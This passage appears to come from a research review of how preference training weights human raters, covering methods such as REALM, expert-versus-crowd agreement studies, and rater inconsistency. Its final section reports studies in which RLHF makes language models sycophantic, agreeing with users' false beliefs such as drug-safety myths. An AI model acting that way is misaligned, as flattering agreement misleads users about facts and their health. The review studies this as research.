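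A second experiment replaced the professors with COVID-19 tests, which also differ in accuracy and price. The researchers simulated a trial of two vaccines, pricing a symptom survey at $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a laboratory RT-PCR test at $62. Their method found the better vaccine while paying for fewer tests than the fixed-period methods. Vaccinating at random and never testing earned slightly more during the trial, but it could not show which vaccine worked.

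Active teacher selection takes each rater's reliability, β, as given rather than learning it along the way, and the researchers offer a separate procedure for estimating it. Every rater judges the same pair, in which one item is known to be better. If a rater picks the worse item with probability P, her estimated β, up to a common scale, is ln(1/P − 1). A rater who is wrong 10% of the time gets 2.20 and one who is wrong 40% of the time gets 0.41, the same as their log-odds weights. In 100 simulations with two raters whose true β values were 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. This is accurate enough to tell a good rater from a nearly random one, but not to rank two fairly good ones. Freedman and colleagues also warn that biased estimates could correlate with education, seniority or cultural background, and the system would then seldom consult some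 groups.

### Learning expertise from crowd labels

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate expertise without an answer key. They train a language model on questions with a fixed list of possible answers, and keep a record of which rater supplied each label. Their formula is

P(rater i gives label y) = s_i × P_model(y) + (1 − s_i) / K,

where K is the number of possible answers, P_model(y) is the probability the language model gives to y, and s_i is the rater's expertise, from 0 to 1. The formula describes a rater who answers as the model would with probability s_i and otherwise guesses at random. Training adjusts the model and every rater's s together to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

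Suppose a question has four options and the model currently gives the rater's label a 10% chance. If her s is 0.9, the formula implies a 78% chance that the label reflects knowledge rather than a guess, so the label gets 78% of its usual weight in training. If her s is 0.1, the label gets only 4%. The label also lowers her s if the model gives it less than the 25% chance it would have under random guessing, and raises her s if the model gives it more.

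Dawid and Skene's procedure needs several raters to answer the same question. REALM can work with one label per question, because the model has learned from other raters' labels on similar questions and its prediction can be checked against that one label.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four datasets with real labels. For WikiAttack and WikiToxicity, more than 4,000 crowdworkers per dataset judged comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages for personal attacks or toxicity. For SentPolarity, 203 crowdworkers judged sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For GoEmotions, 82 trained raters sorted Reddit comments by emotion. The table gives the percent accuracy of a model with 250 million parameters.

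| Training method | WikiAttack | WikiToxicity | SentPolarity | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per item, ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.7 | 84.2 | 62.1 |
| One label per item, REALM | 92.4 | 67.8 | 87.0 | 62.5 |
| All labels, ordinary training | 84.6 | 70.8 | 88.2 | 61.3 |
| All labels, majority vote | 84.9 | 66.6 | 86.7 | 61.6 |
| All labels, Dawid and Skene's procedure | 91.6 | 69.9 | 88.6 | 60.6 |
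| All labels, REALM | 93.5 | 73.1 | 89.3 | 61.5 |
| Reference labels | 96.3 | 74.4 | 90.8 | 70.2 |

On the first three datasets, REALM beat the strongest alternative in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 points. These comparisons also included a model with 780 million parameters. The gain averaged 4.2 points with one label per item, where ordinary training was the only alternative, and 1.6 points with all labels, where the alternatives also included majority voting and Dawid and Skene's procedure.

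These gains probably overstate what a company would see with an ordinary crowd. For each Wikipedia dataset, the researchers kept only the 150 workers who agreed least with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed most, and for SentPolarity only the bottom 20 and the top 20. This leaves out everyone in the middle, where reliable and unreliable raters are hardest to tell apart.

GoEmotions served as a control because its raters were about equally skilled, even after the same selection. On this dataset, REALM scored between 0.2 points below and 0.4 points above the best alternative, which is within the variation between runs. Changing the weights does little when all raters are wrong about equally often. Weighting did no harm here, but the model still scored about 8 points below one trained on the reference labels.

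All four tests count a rater as right when she matches the reference label. That standard is debatable for toxicity, because careful people disagree about it. Ghiasvand and colleagues say they aim to recover the reference label, not to represent the range of opinion. A worker with an unusual but considered view of toxicity would get a low s, much like the minority who preferred gentle comments on poems.

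### What the simulated raters add

Real datasets don't let researchers vary expertise at will, so Ghiasvand and colleagues also simulated raters for five multiple-choice benchmarks. Each pool had three raters, who in most runs labeled separate questions. REALM did better than ordinary training in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5.0 points on average. For the largest model, with random errors, the gain depended heavily on the pool:

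| Accuracy of the three raters | Average gain from REALM |
|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 10% | 3.3 points |
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 8.6 points |
| 90%, 10%, 10% | 17.3 points |

Raters who are right 10% of the time are worse than random, although the paper calls them near-random. On PIQA, a benchmark of two-option questions about everyday physics, guessing would be right half the time. With two such raters in the pool, most of the labels are wrong, and ordinary training brought the largest model down to 26.3%, while REALM reached 76.5%. Without PIQA, the average gain in the bottom row would be 9.0 points.

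REALM identified the one good rater on PIQA even though the other two supplied most of the labels, most likely because the model, a version of Google's Flan-T5, could already answer some of the questions correctly. Its answers would then have matched the good rater's more often early in training. But with one good rater among nine bad ones, REALM's accuracy on PIQA with the 250-million-parameter model fell to 43.6%, worse than guessing. On OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, REALM still reached 53.2% with nine bad raters, against 20.9% for ordinary training. Bad raters do less damage there because their errors are spread over three wrong answers.

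The expertise estimates ranked the raters correctly in every pool of three and almost correctly in pools of five and ten, but the values were rough. On the four benchmarks with more than two options, raters who were right 90% of the time got an s between 0.81 and 0.99, while raters who were right half the time got between 0.33 and 0.82. On PIQA, even the good rater got only 0.28 in the hardest pool. A company could use such scores to decide whose labels to check first, but they would be a poor basis for setting pay.

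Another version of REALM gives each rater a separate s for each subject, so it can handle the pharmacist who knows drugs but not leases. When one model was trained on three benchmarks at once, with raters who were good at some and bad at others, this version beat ordinary training in all 27 configurations, by as much as 11.8 points. However, it needs a label showing which benchmark each question comes from, and real users' questions don't have one.

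Cleaning up the labels before training sometimes worked better than estimating expertise during training. In the 90%, 50%, 10% pool, with every rater answering every question, Dawid and Skene's label-cleaning procedure was ahead of REALM on four of the five benchmarks after 200 training steps, but REALM was ahead on four after 2,000. Ghiasvand and colleagues attribute the change to the model gradually memorizing errors left in the cleaned labels, which the procedure cannot revise once training has begun.

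### When errors are systematic

Random errors are the easiest kind to remove, so Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested raters who make systematic errors. When wrong, these raters always pick the option a fixed number of places after the correct one, continuing from the top of the list if they reach the end. In the pool with one good rater, the largest model's average gain was 17.3 points with random errors but 4.8 with systematic ones. The researchers conclude that predictable errors partly hide which raters are unreliable.

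A flaw in the simulation is a more likely cause. The paper's formula puts the three raters' wrong answers one, two and three places after the correct one. On a two-option question, moving two places leads back to the correct answer, so the middle rater is always right. On PubMedQA, a biomedical benchmark with three options, moving three places does the same, so the last rater is always right. The reported scores fit this explanation. The three pools differ only in the middle rater, and on PIQA, a two-option benchmark, models given ordinary training scored exactly the same with all three pools at every model size.

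The other three benchmarks have four or five options and don't have this problem. In the pool with one good rater, REALM's gain on these benchmarks averaged 7.3 points with systematic errors and 6.9 with random ones, so there is no sign that systematic errors made its task harder. The flaw also accounts for most of the configurations in which REALM did worse than ordinary training. Seven of those ten were on PubMedQA with systematic errors, where the supposedly bad last rater never made a mistake.

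Even without the flaw, these errors are not shared, because each rater's wrong answers lean in a different direction. A third condition comes closer by making all the raters' wrong answers lean towards the same neighboring option, and REALM's gains were at least about as large as with random errors. But the raters still went wrong on questions chosen at random. None of the conditions tests a shared misconception, which causes errors on a particular subject and which a language model can learn from the wording of the questions. If most raters believe that ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets, the model will probably learn the same mistake and then lower the pharmacist's s for disagreeing.

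### From fixed answers to preference pairs

REALM covers questions with a fixed list of answers. Preference labels fit this format because they have two options, "A is better" or "B is better", but REALM's estimates of expertise were weakest with two options. The models were also small, with at most 780 million parameters, and Ghiasvand and colleagues note that stronger models may already resist some of the noise.

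*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to comparisons, estimating the items' rewards and each rater's β together. β ranges from 1 for a good rater, through 0 for a random one, to −1 for one who deliberately picks the worse item. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on real and synthetic data, especially when many raters answer at random. The method scores a fixed set of items, so it would need a further step to score responses that no rater has compared.

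Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply Dawid and Skene's approach to raters' choices, then give more weight in DPO to pairs on which reliable raters agree. Every pair gets at least half the maximum weight. If five equally reliable raters split 3–2, the pair gets little more than that minimum, while a unanimous pair gets more. Huang and colleagues report better results than with standard DPO. However, if all five raters shared a misconception, the resulting unanimous pair would get the highest weight available.

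Weights can also apply to individual labels. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) keep a label at full weight if the model agrees with it or only mildly contradicts it, lower the weight if the contradiction is stronger, and reverse the label if it is strong enough. The trained model's win rate did not fall as they raised the share of flipped training labels from 10% to 30%. They also prove that if the reward gap is 1 and flipped and sound labels are equally common, even someone who knew the true rewards would misjudge whether a label had been flipped 27% of the time. The method does not take into account who gave the label. If a model has learned a misconception from the crowd, a pharmacist's corrections are the labels it contradicts most strongly, so the method could reverse them.

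*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving less weight to raters who answer inconsistently and to items on which the framing of the question changes the answer. That would catch careless raters, but it may miss raters who sincerely believe a myth, since they can answer consistently.

### Inferring which users pay attention

A company that collects comparisons from its users faces a further problem, because it cannot easily insert test questions into their conversations. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Users who read carefully should choose the stronger model's response more often than chance, while those who click at random should choose it half the time. In their formula,

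P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2),

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74 and a user chooses the stronger model 62% of the time, her η is 0.5. The calculation uses only her record of choices and never looks at the questions or responses.

The method cannot estimate μ from the choices alone. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or mostly guessing if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs, so the method still needs a small amount of trusted feedback. In most of their analysis, they also assume that μ is the same for everyone.

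One study tested whether filtering out less attentive users improves training, using 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. Attentive choices followed the scores of an existing reward model, and the rest were random. The study used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, either on everyone's choices or on those of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate over its starting version in all four main comparisons, by 1 to 6 percentage points.

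The gain depends on how different the two response models are:

| μ | Win rate, all users | Win rate, inferred attentive users | Win rate, truly attentive users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When μ is 0.5, attentive and careless users choose each model equally often, so the filter can't tell them apart. Even when μ is 0.74, 50 choices from one user alone give only a rough estimate of her η. For the user with an η of 0.5, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.29.

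In the simulation, the same reward model determined every attentive user's preferences, so users could differ only in attentiveness. Real users also differ in what they ask and what they know. Suppose a pharmacist mostly asks about drug interactions, and the stronger model's answers on that topic are better written but no more accurate. She might choose the weaker model's answers half the time after reading both carefully, and the filter would class her as careless. Cai and Li recognize that μ can vary with users' questions and suggest grouping similar users or taking the questions into account. Either change would help only if the company could establish μ separately for pharmacists' questions.

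### The missing test of claimed expertise

All these methods are either given the raters' true reliability or infer it from the raters' labels. Companies that hire specialists usually start with claimed expertise instead. We found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that weights raters by credentials or self-reported expertise in preference training and then checks whether the model improves, though a company may have run one privately.

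The closest substitute is an older simulation that shows what can happen when a system assumes the wrong accuracy for its trainers. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) used eight simulated trainers to tell a Pac-Man program whether its moves were right or wrong. The trainers' accuracy ranged from 20% to 90%. A version that estimated each trainer's accuracy as it played earned more reward than a version that assumed all were right 80% of the time.

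In tests with a single trainer, a wrong assumption about the trainer's accuracy severely harmed performance. When the program learned how often the trainer was wrong, a trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the opposite of the less accurate trainer's verdict was usually correct.

Yamagata and colleagues assumed the same accuracy for every trainer, whereas weighting by credentials would give raters different weights. Their trainers also judged single moves in a small game that had a best move. A more direct test would use preference pairs from people with known qualifications to train three reward models, one with equal weights, one with weights based on credentials and one with weights based on measured reliability. Comparing the three on questions with known answers would show whether credentials add information that a short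 test of the rater would miss. Researchers would have to verify the qualifications first, since some raters' credentials are fraudulent.

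## Measurements of how far experts and non-experts agree

Giving experts' labels extra weight is easiest to justify when experts mostly agree with one another and differ from non-experts. Researchers have looked for both patterns in medicine, ordinary chatbot conversations and fiction, and the results depend heavily on what the raters judged.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health problems. The responses came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, with 90 from each. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going over the rating scales and discussing practice examples. They then worked independently, without knowing which model had written which response, and scored each one from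 1 to 5 on eight factors.

The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist and for the average of all three. By the usual cutoffs, anything below 0.40 is poor and anything from 0.75 up is excellent. The last column shows how many psychiatrists a company would have to average to reach 0.75. It comes from the standard formula

ICC of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of raters and ρ is the ICC for one of them.

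| Factor | One psychiatrist | Average of three | Psychiatrists needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 | 32 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 | 16 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 | 14 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 | 12 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | 0.44 | 12 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 | 9 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.53 | 8 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 | 8 |

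Agreement is near the bottom of the scale even on correctness, or whether a response fits the clinical evidence. Psychiatrists also disagree when they diagnose patients. In field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, kappas ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

These ICCs may exaggerate the problem for preference training. An ICC is a share of the total variation, so it is low whenever the responses are similar in quality, even if the raters' scores are close together. The typical score was only about half a point from the average of the three raters. An ICC also counts a consistent difference in strictness between raters as disagreement. Psychiatrist A averaged 4.19 and psychiatrist C averaged 3.64. If C had given every response half a point less than A, the two would still have chosen the same response from any pair. Jafari and colleagues did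 not collect comparisons, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement would remain in preference pairs.

The widest gap was on boundaries, meaning how clearly a response conveys the limits of what an AI can offer. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Psychiatrist A gave 170 responses a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. C said in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy.

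The harm scores are harder to interpret because the paper's methods section describes 5 as the best score on every factor, while its results section treats a high harm score as a sign of more harm. The paper therefore concludes that C, who averaged more than 4.7 on both harm factors, saw the most danger in the responses. If the methods section is right, C saw them as nearly harmless. That seems more likely, because otherwise almost every response would have scored close to the maximum for harm.

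The psychiatrists disagreed more on dangerous topics. Their scores were on average 0.60 points from their shared mean for responses that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for responses that might punish ADHD behavior. Jafari and colleagues single out suicide and self-harm, although in their figures the psychiatrists disagreed just as much about responses that might reinforce hallucinations as about suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD is 0.14 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26), so it is probably real but may be very small.

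In the interviews, A cared most about whether a response could hurt someone, B about whether it would keep a person engaged enough to seek help, and C about whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects three coherent clinical philosophies and that an average of the scores represents none of them. The boundaries scores support this well, because C's stated rule predicts them, but the evidence for the other factors is weaker. The interviews took place after the rating, and each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study cannot distinguish a settled philosophy from lapses of attention or a change of mood.

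Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer training sessions would help, since the psychiatrists could agree only if some of them gave up a defensible position. The dispute over boundaries, though, is largely about whether a response must say that it comes from an AI, and a company could settle that in its instructions. The psychiatrists' scores would then be closer, but the company would still not know which rule is better for patients. Jafari and colleagues prefer to have experts declare their approach in advance and to record it with each score. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its callers. Developers of a general-purpose chatbot can't choose weights this way because they can't know who the next user will be.

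### Doctors with checklists and judges of business plans

Experts still disagree when the questions are more specific. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that tests how models handle medical conversations, includes 60,896 grades in which physicians judged whether a response met one of 34 shared criteria, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). *MeditronFO* (2026) compared each physician's grades with those of the other physicians who had judged the same response, and found a macro F1 of 0.672. F1 measures how well two sets of labels match on one category, and macro F1 averages it over "met" and "not met". When two raters use "met" equally often, kappa equals twice the macro F1 minus one, so 0.672 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.34.

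*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied how three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues then tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, reproduce each person's exact scores. With no examples to learn from, the model matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2% of the time, so no single standard for a good proposal would fit them all.

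The researchers also asked the experts to describe their criteria. They edited the model using each expert's professional background, then added the stated criteria. This lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 points, and raised it for only one. If experts can't fully put their standards into words, the rubrics they write will leave out some of what the experts know. Lin and colleagues also point out that the experts described their criteria after scoring, so the descriptions may be rationalizations.

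Another possible cause is the small model. Its accuracy on innovativeness averaged 4%, which is worse than random guessing on a ten-point scale. The model was probably using the wrong part of the scale, so its low accuracy is weak evidence about whether expert judgment can be put into rules.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

MultiPref is one of the few public datasets that can show whether experts and non-experts judge chatbots differently. It has about 10,000 preference pairs, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two experts. The experts are people with a relevant graduate degree (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025, *ResponseRank*), so the category is based on claimed expertise.

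*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.268 among all of MultiPref's raters together and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. Both figures use a version of kappa that treats a wide gap between two answers as worse than a narrow one. MultiPref's raters compared two responses directly, while HelpSteer2's raters scored each response separately and the researchers subtracted one score from the other. The datasets also used different prompts, so MultiPref's lower kappa does not show that mixing in experts lowers agreement.

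Raters disagreed about which response was better, with at least one holding a clear preference, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. To find out why, three of the researchers read 50 such pairs from each dataset and noted every cause that seemed to apply. Length was the most common cause, noted in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Formatting was noted in 20% and 32%, and prompts that could reasonably mean two things in 20% and 22%. In 20% of the MultiPref pairs and none of the HelpSteer2 pairs, raters disagreed about which of two refusals was better.

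Factual errors and other defects in the responses played a part in 14% of the disputed pairs from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. Knowing the subject should help most in these disputes. The count of errors may be too low because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs. They would easily notice a difference in length, but could miss a wrong drug dose that only the expert raters had spotted.

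Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the expert and crowdworker labels in MultiPref. The two experts disagree on 50.1% of pairs, which leaves no majority, so Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these, counting ties as a label, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. If the split pairs are included, the rate of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for resolving splits.

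Chance alone could produce the 9.2%, even if expertise made no difference. If each of the four raters independently had an 82% chance of choosing the better response, the two groups would pick opposite winners in about 9% of the pairs on which each group was unanimous. To isolate the effect of expertise, a researcher would need to check whether an expert and a crowdworker disagree more often than two experts or two crowdworkers do.

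Jha's other dataset, the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, also gives reason for caution. The benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts judged some of the same comparisons. On the 246 that needed no rule for resolving splits, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Both groups could claim expertise, yet they differed about as much as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did.

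These differences largely cancel out when the aim is to rank whole models. MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers ranked the dataset's six models in the same order. Jha estimates a 28% chance that at least one model would have changed place, rising to 86% with ten models spread over the same range. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so it benefits less from this canceling. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favor one response about as strongly on pairs that raters disagree about as on pairs they agree about.

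No published experiment appears to have trained one reward model on MultiPref's expert labels and another on its crowd labels. Jha expects the differences between the groups to carry over into reward models, but did not test this. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a related experiment in which DPO training included a separate reliability estimate for each of MultiPref's 227 raters. The estimates were high for most raters, but not for a sizable minority. Models trained this way did better than models trained with ordinary DPO. Comparing the estimates for raters with and without degrees would be an easy way to test whether degrees predict reliability.

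Jha tested language models as judges. Three of them agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. One possible reason is that developers had tuned these judges on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha had no record of their training data. Swapping the order of the two responses also reversed the judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs.

### Trained and general readers of fiction

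The clearest gap between experts and non-experts is in literary writing. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers from leading US creative writing programs, most of them master's students. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task with the same instructions and sample excerpts. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works.

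The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees, recruited online, then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. In one set of comparisons, participants chose the better-written passage, and in the other, they chose the passage closer in style to an original excerpt by the author.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, in which a value above 1 favors the AI passage. They divide the odds that a reader chose the AI passage by the odds that she chose the human one. Because she had to choose one of the two, this works out as

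odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²,

where p is the share of comparisons that the AI passage won. The square makes the preferences look more lopsided than they were. The paper describes the trained readers' ratios of 0.16 and 0.13 for prompted text as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing, but the formula implies that they chose the human passage only about 2.5 to 2.8 times as often as the AI one.

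| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Prompted AI: share of wins | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI: share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Trained readers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

Trained readers clearly rejected the prompted AI text, while general readers saw no difference in style and thought the AI text slightly better written. After fine-tuning, both groups favored the AI text. The gap between them shrank from about 31 to 12 percentage points on quality and from about 22 to 6 on style, but remained statistically significant on both.

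A companion paper, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, used the same 28 trained readers, along with 131 general readers, and took a majority vote on each pair. With fine-tuning, the gap between the two groups fell from 38.7 points to 6.7 on quality and from 19.3 points to almost nothing on style. Neither remaining gap was statistically significant, but a majority vote on only 90 fine-tuned pairs could easily miss a gap as large as the one in the larger study. Together, the two papers show that fine-tuning narrowed the difference in taste but probably did not remove it.

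Trained readers also agreed more among themselves (kappas of 0.41 to 0.67) than general readers in the larger study did (0.08 to 0.26). A group can have a low kappa and still have a real overall preference. If every general reader had a 57% chance of choosing the AI passage, whatever the passages were like, kappa would be zero and the group would still favor AI.

Readers had to explain their choices, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that general readers tended to praise text that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences. Trained readers wrote more, quoted particular lines, and discussed imagery, syntax and the narrator's point of view. General readers did not mark down text that software could identify as AI-generated, but trained readers did, partly because it was full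 of clichés.

Trained readers' advantage in judging style looks like knowledge, because the passages can be compared with an original. Their judgments of quality are closer to taste, and their high agreement may come from having attended similar programs. The human passages they preferred were also written by peers with the same training. A company that wants its model to please the public could reasonably follow the general readers, but its reward model will then learn to favor prose that trained readers reject by nearly three to one.

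### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some disagreement between raters comes from inconsistency within individual raters. Lin and colleagues asked their experts to score some of the business proposals again after about three months. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The sample may have been tiny, since every percentage they report for this test is a multiple of 12.5%, or one eighth.

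*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving less weight to inconsistent raters, and looks for such raters in two existing datasets. In PRISM, one rater scored the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 raters scored the harmfulness of prompts out of 100. One gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Such extremes were unusual, but a rater's scores for two PluriHarms prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

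Inconsistent raters in PluriHarms were also more permissive. The less consistent half gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company would have to repeat questions to find these raters.

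The new verdicts are not necessarily better. Part of the link between consistency and severity may come from how the researchers measured inconsistency. They counted differences of at least 15 points between a rater's scores for similar prompts. A rater who gives every prompt 100, the most severe score, will never show such a difference. Filtering by consistency would keep that rater and might remove a more thoughtful one whose scores vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way would improve a reward model.

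### What agreement implies about accuracy

The rate at which two raters disagree limits how accurate they can be on average. When they give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least their rate of disagreement, whether or not their errors are independent. In MultiPref, experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. If every pair had one correct label (A is better, B is better, or a tie), the experts would have been right at most about 75% of the time on average. Many of those pairs have no single correct label, however, and the limit does not apply to them.

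Agreement between raters doesn't guarantee a minimum level of accuracy, because raters can make the same mistakes. The same is true of a model's agreement with experts. *MeditronFO* reports that Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, matched the physicians' HealthBench grades slightly better than the physicians matched one another, with a macro F1 of 0.698 against 0.672. Gemma is therefore good at predicting how a typical physician will grade, including any mistake that most physicians make.

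Researchers could in principle check some of the psychiatrists' judgments independently. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that clinicians predict suicide only slightly better than chance. This could be measured because the patients' later outcomes were known. Ratings of chatbot responses have no such follow-up. As psychiatrist B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Researchers could still test parts of a response, for instance by checking its medical claims against trial results or recording whether people who read it went on to seek help.

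## Training experiments in which models learn raters' mistakes and tastes

Training can make a mistake that many raters share more common in the model's answers than it was in their judgments.

### How training amplifies a mistake

When raters approve wrong answers, the reward model learns what those answers have in common, such as a confident tone. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model's answers more confident, even on questions that the raters would have judged correctly.

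Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics of one kind of mistake, agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose users say that ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects them otherwise. Raters choose an agreeing response over a correction 62% of the time, which gives it a reward about 0.5 higher. Reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5/τ), where τ is again the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. With τ at 0.5, the rate of agreement rises from 30% to 54%. With τ at 0.25, it rises to 76%, well above the 62% of comparisons in which raters preferred agreement.

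If raters had instead chosen the correction 62% of the time, the same training would have cut agreement to 14% or 5%. The result also depends on the starting rate. A model that agrees 1% of the time before training reaches only 3% or 7%, because it produces few agreeing responses for training to reinforce.

This example gives every agreeing response the same reward. When rewards vary, training can increase or reduce agreement depending on how strong it is. Suppose the model has ten equally likely ways of agreeing. Raters choose each of nine over the correction 60% of the time, but choose the tenth, which is blatantly dangerous, only 1% of the time. The average reward for agreeing is then slightly lower than the reward for the correction, so very weak training reduces agreement. Stronger training increases it because the model drops the dangerous response and keeps the other nine, so raters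 can teach a model to make subtle errors even if they catch every blatant one.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreeing with a mistaken user. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and for each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then tried best-of-N sampling, which means generating N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favored it and less common on the others.

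### Do raters really prefer agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data using 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful, assertive or in line with the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though the raters also favored truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

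The same researchers tested 266 popular misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access compared a persuasive defense of each misconception with a correction that explained the error. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. Anthropic had trained the reward model behind Claude 2 on both human and AI judgments. It scored the persuasive defense higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time, and higher than an explained correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The test was close to a worst case, since each defense was the best of 4,096 attempts by a model instructed to be sycophantic.

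Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Best-of-N sampling with another Anthropic model reduced the repetition of users' mistakes. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or imitating written answers probably contributed.

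Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) sorts users' claims by whether they were valid. It covers Anthropic's data, votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset from raters in five countries. The table shows how often the more agreeable response was preferred minus how often the less agreeable one was, in percentage points.

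| Type of claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

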